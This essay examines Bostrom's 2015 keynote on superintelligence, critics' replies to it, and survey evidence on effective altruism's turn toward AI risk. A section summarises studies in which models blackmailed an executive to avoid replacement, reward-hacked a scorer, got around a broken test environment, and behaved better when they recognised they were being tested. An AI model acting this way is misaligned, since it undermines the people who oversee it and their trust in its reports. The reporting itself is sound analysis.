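Many critics pointed out that the people who built AI weren't worried. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes a Popular Science article that made this argument. The survey partly rebuts it. The most-cited authors who replied gave an existential catastrophe an average probability of 8%, which is much lower than the 24% from respondents at the conferences on artificial general intelligence, but not negligible. The objection has some force against the combined figure of 18%.

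People often suggested switching a dangerous machine off, but in his TED talk Bostrom replied that we might depend on it too heavily, as we do on the internet, and that a clever opponent would plan for the attempt. Chimpanzees, for example, had reasons to stop humanity but never managed to. He also didn't trust a sealed computer to contain a superintelligence. Human hackers regularly find bugs and talk employees into handing over passwords, and a superintelligence could probably do better.

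*Bostrom should modify his standard reply*, by a reader on the forum LessWrong, argues that this reply is incomplete because even a perfect box would protect us only from the machine inside it. Somebody else could build another machine and let it out. This strengthens Bostrom's case for working on safe goals. Another reader complained that the talk gave no impression that anyone was already working on the problem.

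Matthews raised several other doubts, including whether intelligence alone would give a machine power and whether AI might work as a tool with no aims of its own. In *A response to Matthews on AI risk* (2015), Ryan Carey replied that a superintelligence could make money by trading, break into other computers and control military devices. Even a tool with no aims would, if it were powerful enough, let its owner dominate everyone else. That danger is serious but different from the one Bostrom described, and giving the machine safe goals wouldn't remove it.

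Earthbound Report objected that effective altruists rely on measuring results, which is impossible when the threat is entirely theoretical. Bostrom had no measurements in 2015. He argued for starting early because researchers could make some progress and able people would already be in place when the problem became clearer. That is a reasonable argument for building a field, but donors could not use it to tell how much good a particular grant had done.

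### What has happened since?

Researchers can now study real systems, and some of their findings resemble Bostrom's examples. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in invented business settings. In one scenario, a model handling a company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. This shows that a current system can take harmful steps to avoid replacement without anyone telling it to. But the researchers had deliberately left it few other options, and they knew of no such case in ordinary use.

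Models have also cheated on ordinary programming tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes raised its score by exploiting the scoring software. In one task, it was supposed to write a fast program, but it found the answer the scoring software had already calculated and returned that instead. So the gap between what people ask for and what they want is a practical problem, as Bostrom expected.

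The smiling example looks dated in one respect, because today's language models can easily explain why nobody who asks for smiles wants electrodes. That makes Bostrom's hope of machines that learn our values more realistic. It doesn't resolve his worry, because he had already written that a machine might understand what its programmers meant and still pursue the goal they gave it.

His doubts about containment have gained some support. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024) describes a hacking exercise in which the target computer failed to start. The model found a mistake in the test system's setup, used it to start a new copy of the target, and read the answer from there. OpenAI had given it a hacking task, so the episode is evidence that it can get around barriers, not that it would try to escape.

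AI has progressed through the range of human ability more unevenly than Bostrom suggested. In his TED talk, he imagined AI taking many years to reach the level of a "village idiot" and then passing Witten moments later. Machines have instead surpassed most people at some very hard tasks before matching them at everything. It is still unclear whether a fast takeoff could follow.

It is hardest to establish whether good behaviour will last as machines become more capable. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained o3 not to deceive people or act covertly, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, and behaved better when they did, so the researchers couldn't rule out that this explained part of the improvement. Good test results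 are therefore limited reassurance about how a more capable model would behave when nobody was checking, and Bostrom's treacherous turn remains possible.

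## Did the talk help turn effective altruism towards AI?

Effective altruists gave AI much more weight in the decade after Bostrom's talk, but this shift had begun before he spoke. Written sources link it far more closely to his earlier work and to a few donors than to the talk.

### The reaction in August 2015

By 11 August, nine days after the conference closed, The Chronicle of Philanthropy had summarised Matthews's Vox article about the conference. In the article, Matthews worried that effective altruism, which had started mostly as a fight against global poverty, was turning into a way to fund computer science research that might prevent an AI apocalypse. Several people at the conference told him that poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison. He wasn't hostile to the movement, and in the same article he praised GiveWell for pushing donors towards evidence.

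Boing Boing (2015) reprinted the calculation behind that phrase. About 108 billion people had lived by 2015. If humanity lasts another 50 million years on current trends, the total will be about 3 quadrillion, and those 108 billion will make up 0.0036% of it. Matthews then turned to the much larger numbers in Bostrom's 2013 paper. Bostrom had written that a tiny reduction in existential risk was worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. Matthews meant to show how extravagant the argument was, but he restated this as a hundred billion more lives, which understated Bostrom's figure by a factor of about a billion.

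According to excerpts in the blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021), the common reply to Matthews's doubts was that even a very small chance of reducing AI risk outweighed relieving poverty. Matthews answered that nobody could tell whether a donation cut the risk by 10^-17 or by 10^-66. Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex thought 10^-66 was too small to be anyone's honest estimate. He calculated a 10^-65 chance that, on the day of a tied presidential election, a researcher would hold a second winning lottery ticket in a row and be struck by a tornado, a meteorite and a terrorist bomb. His calculation rules out 10^-66 as an estimate but gives no reason to believe 10^-17. Alexander gave less than a third of his donations to charities working on existential risk.

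Matthews also thought the movement's interest in AI came from its membership. He described the movement as "very white, very male" and full of people from the tech industry, and thought computer science majors had persuaded one another that computer science research was the best way to save the world. Carey replied in *A response to Matthews on AI risk* that critics call people who worry about AI uninformed if they aren't computer scientists and self-serving if they are. He pointed out that Bostrom began as a philosopher, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, had set out to build AI before he switched to making it safe. These examples show that the people who developed the arguments weren't all promoting their own field, but they don't explain why a room full of tech workers found the arguments so convincing, which was Matthews's point.

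Sebastian Farquhar and Michelle Hutchinson, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, were more conciliatory. They said that people focused on AI were a minority, that GiveWell and Giving What We Can still worked mainly on poverty, and that dismissing the suffering of the poor was indefensible. They added that, just before the superintelligence panel, the audience had heard from Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's giving to education, development and renewable energy. They accepted that effective altruists could be self-congratulatory, but still thought that someone looking for the best way to help should follow the reasoning even to unexpected conclusions. They also thought it sensible for some people to start working on AI before the problem became urgent.

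Kaufman made the case for global poverty at the conference. He had expected to join a panel, learned about two hours beforehand that he was giving a talk, and skipped lunch to write it. In the text version, *Why Global Poverty?* (2015), he compares what a government will pay to save a life with what a donor has to pay. The US Environmental Protection Agency would accept a cost of up to $9.1 million to prevent one death. GiveWell's very rough estimate for malaria nets was $2,300 a life, so $9.1 million spent on nets could save nearly 4,000 people.

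Kaufman agreed that few people worked on AI risk, which usually makes an extra donation more useful, but he objected that researchers couldn't tell whether their work was helping. A poverty charity can run experiments, or give people cash and let them choose what they need. Researchers who prove theorems about future machines could win the respect of mathematicians and still have no way to find out that they were working on the wrong theorems. This is a better objection than Matthews's because it applies even if an AI catastrophe is likely. It is weaker today because researchers can try safety methods on real models, though the results are less reliable when a model recognises that it is being tested.

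### How far did priorities shift?

AI was already a substantial interest within effective altruism more than a year before Bostrom's keynote. The first survey of the movement dates from May 2014, before *Superintelligence* came out. In *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, Hurford, Reese and colleagues analysed answers from 813 people who described themselves as effective altruists. Respondents could support as many causes as they liked. Poverty had 579 supporters and AI risk had 332, about four in ten respondents. Seventy-seven had donated to MIRI, more than to any other charity except GiveWell's three recommended ones.

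The four-in-ten figure may well be too high. LessWrong advertised the survey on its main page, while Giving What We Can didn't email its members about it, and LessWrong readers were more likely to support work on existential risk. Gregory Lewis, commenting on the forum post that announced *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, said he wouldn't be surprised if the survey had oversampled LessWrong readers by 5–10%, or by a factor of three. Even a biased sample can give a minimum, though. Ben Todd, co-founder of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated that the whole movement had one to two thousand people. If it had 2,000 members and nobody who missed the survey cared about AI, the 332 supporters would still be 17% of it.

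The next survey came in November 2015, three months after the talk. According to *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*, 37% of 2,352 effective altruists made poverty their top priority. Cause prioritisation came second with 9.4%, so AI can't have had more than that. If the talk converted many people, most of them hadn't yet put AI first. The apparent fall in support for poverty, from 71% in 2014 to 37%, comes from a change in the question, from which causes people supported to which one they put first.

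| Survey | Effective altruists or responses | What people could say | Poverty | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | 813 | Support any number of causes | 71% supported it | 41% supported it |
| November 2015 | 2,352 | Name a top priority | 37% | 9.4% at most |
| 2022 | About 3,000 | Rate each cause | Among the three highest | Among the three highest |
| 2024 | About 1,850 | Rate each cause on five levels, from no resources to top priority | 30% top priority; about 70% top or near-top | 35% top priority; about 70% top or near-top |

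The surveys in between show priorities shifting. *Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time?* compared newcomers with earlier members, and also examined how the views of people who answered in both 2015 and 2017 had changed. It found support for some version of the claim that effective altruists were moving away from global poverty as a cause. In 2018 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that analyses the surveys, still found poverty ahead of AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks combined, though its lead was much smaller than when these risks were counted separately.

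A year later, Rethink Priorities reported that 42% of effective altruists had changed their main cause since joining. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks. So about a quarter of all respondents had moved away from global poverty. By 2022, according to *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, poverty, AI and biosecurity stood apart from the other causes.

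In the latest survey, AI and poverty are level at the top. Pedersen and Moss (2025), in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, traced the causes' average ratings back to 2015, when poverty clearly led. These averages are a better guide to the trend than the shares of people who rated each cause a top priority. In 2024, those shares total 106% for AI, poverty, animal welfare, biosecurity and mental health, so some people must have given that rating to more than one cause.

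The labels for causes have also changed. In 2014, people who cared about AI had to choose "Existential risk (artificial intelligence)". Moss and Schmiess list the option in a later survey as "Reducing risks from artificial intelligence", which someone with no view about extinction could choose out of concern for people alive today. Poverty has become the broader category "global health and poverty". In a comment on *EA Survey 2017 Series Cause Area Preferences*, one reader complained that the list mixed goals, such as animal welfare, with methods, such as politics. Small differences between years therefore mean little, but a rise as long and steady as AI's is hard to attribute to changes in wording.

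Survey results also depend on who answers. Pedersen and Moss asked how the movement should divide its resources. People who considered themselves highly engaged allocated 38.9% to longtermist causes, those aimed at the very long-term future or at global catastrophes, and 29.6% to helping people in the near term. Less engaged people allocated 29.7% and 45.8%, respectively. A survey that reaches more of the highly engaged members will therefore make the movement look more interested in AI.

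Matthews was right that the movement was mostly male. In 2014, 75% of those who gave their gender were men. But when Pedersen and Moss compared several characteristics at once, being a man was only marginally linked to giving more to longtermist causes, while engagement was strongly linked to it. Their analysis didn't include working in technology, so it didn't test the part of Matthews's theory about computer scientists.

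### What was already under way in 2015?

AI risk research was already receiving money before Bostrom and Musk appeared together on the conference panel. Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million to pass on to researchers in the field. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's institute at about $1 million each, so Musk's donation could have paid for both for five years. The forum's *July Open Thread* reported that $7 million, mostly his, had already gone out in grants.

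Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was also already well into its work on AI risk by the time of the talk. Its *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes how staff paused their investigation of the subject when they heard about the Future of Life Institute's January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. They kept up with important new material, including Bostrom's book, and attended the conference. Afterwards they studied the institute's open letter and its list of research priorities. In May, Beckstead interviewed Bostrom as part of Open Philanthropy's investigation of global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy then contributed to the same grants programme as Musk, as MIRI noted, and published its findings on AI in August.

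By 2016, Open Philanthropy had made AI safety a priority area. The keynote may have encouraged its staff, but they had begun moving towards it before the talk.

Large donors can change a movement's priorities without persuading most of its members, because they decide which organisations can hire. Matthews still had this worry in 2022, when he wrote in *How effective altruism went from a niche movement* that effective altruism had changed his life overwhelmingly for the better, but that he feared for a movement whose future depended so much on a handful of very rich people.

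Bostrom's connections with the founders go back much further than any of this. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, gives the fullest account of them:

- Ord was working with Bostrom by 2004. He was a researcher at Bostrom's institute in 2007 when he thought of Giving What We Can, and Bostrom helped to design its first logo.
- Jason Matheny, whom Ord credits with introducing him to measures of cost-effectiveness in public health, was by 2006 describing work on existential risk as the cheapest way to save lives through donations.
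- Wiblin was blogging about Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's ideas from 2009.
- Beckstead won an essay competition at Bostrom's institute with part of his doctoral thesis, which argued that shaping the far future was overwhelmingly important.

Beckstead had accepted the main argument years before he interviewed Bostrom for Open Philanthropy. In 2012, MacAskill wrote that new effective altruists tended to arrive caring about poverty or animals, and that arguments about existential risk often won them over later. The 2019 survey shows that many people made this shift.

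Gleiberman goes further and argues that AI and existential risk were the leaders' real agenda from the start, and that the movement used poverty to attract recruits and gain credibility. Drawing on 4,836 documents, chosen from more than 12,000 collected over four years, Gleiberman makes a strong case that the leaders' interest in existential risk wasn't new. The claim about poverty is less convincing. Many of the documents are public forum posts, so the leaders weren't hiding their views from anyone who looked. Gleiberman chose not to interview members, expecting them to be less candid than they were online. A principle as broad as doing the most good can also lead sincere people to very different causes, depending on what they believe about the future.

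LessWrong was another route to the same ideas. Yudkowsky published much of his early work on AI there, and 31% of survey respondents in 2014 had first heard of effective altruism through the site, more than twice as many as had heard of it from a friend. Even allowing for oversampling of LessWrong users, many members had probably encountered the case for AI safety before they heard of effective altruism.

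### Progress in AI

None of these events explains why ratings for AI kept rising after 2022. Pedersen and Moss found that between 2022 and 2024, ratings rose for AI and animal welfare but fell for biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks. Agreement that the very long-term future is the most important consideration also fell by about 0.1 points on a five-point scale.

AI's rapid improvement and spread into everyday life seem to explain the change better than Bostrom's argument about the size of the future. If that argument had caused the change, the other existential risks would probably have gained too. Someone who expects very powerful systems within ten years can worry about them for the sake of people already alive. One reader of the 2024 results made this point and asked why anyone should class AI as a longtermist cause.

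But the older argument still matters to many supporters. People who gave AI a high rating wanted to spend almost twice as large a share on longtermist causes, and were more likely to say that the far future matters most. Bostrom's reasoning may explain why effective altruists took AI seriously so early, and progress in the technology may explain why more of them did later.

Effective altruist organisations also moved towards AI. According to Gleiberman, AI and other existential risks had topped 80,000 Hours' list of the world's most pressing problems since 2016. In 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on advanced AI.

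### The talk and the rest of Bostrom's work

No one is known to have credited the keynote with changing their priorities. Carey and Alexander both defended work on existential risk within weeks of the conference without mentioning the keynote, and MIRI discussed only Bostrom's remark on the panel. That is little written response to a talk given to the movement's most committed members, some of whom wrote prolifically.

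There is evidence that Bostrom's work as a whole influenced effective altruism. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* (2022) names him and the philosopher Peter Singer as sources of the movement's philosophy. *Superintelligence* reached people whom Yudkowsky's blog posts hadn't. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, Singer and Derek Parfit, two of the moral philosophers effective altruists most admired, considered it an important work, and Musk recommended it on Twitter.

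That makes it hard to treat the book, the Puerto Rico conference and Musk's donation as alternatives to Bostrom's influence. Bostrom wrote the book, spoke at the conference, and had impressed Musk. They are alternatives only to the talk as an explanation for the turn towards AI, and all three came before the talk.

The shift towards AI seems to have been under way before the talk. The organisers gave Bostrom a keynote and put him on a panel with Musk to discuss superintelligence, so they already thought their members should hear about it. The conference may have sped up the shift by bringing together people who could fund AI safety and people who could work on it, but it would be very hard to separate the effect of Bostrom's talk from that of the panel or of informal conversations.

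A small effect could also have gone undetected. A survey of two thousand people wouldn't pick up three or four who heard Bostrom and changed careers, but the field was small enough in 2015 for that many people to make a difference.
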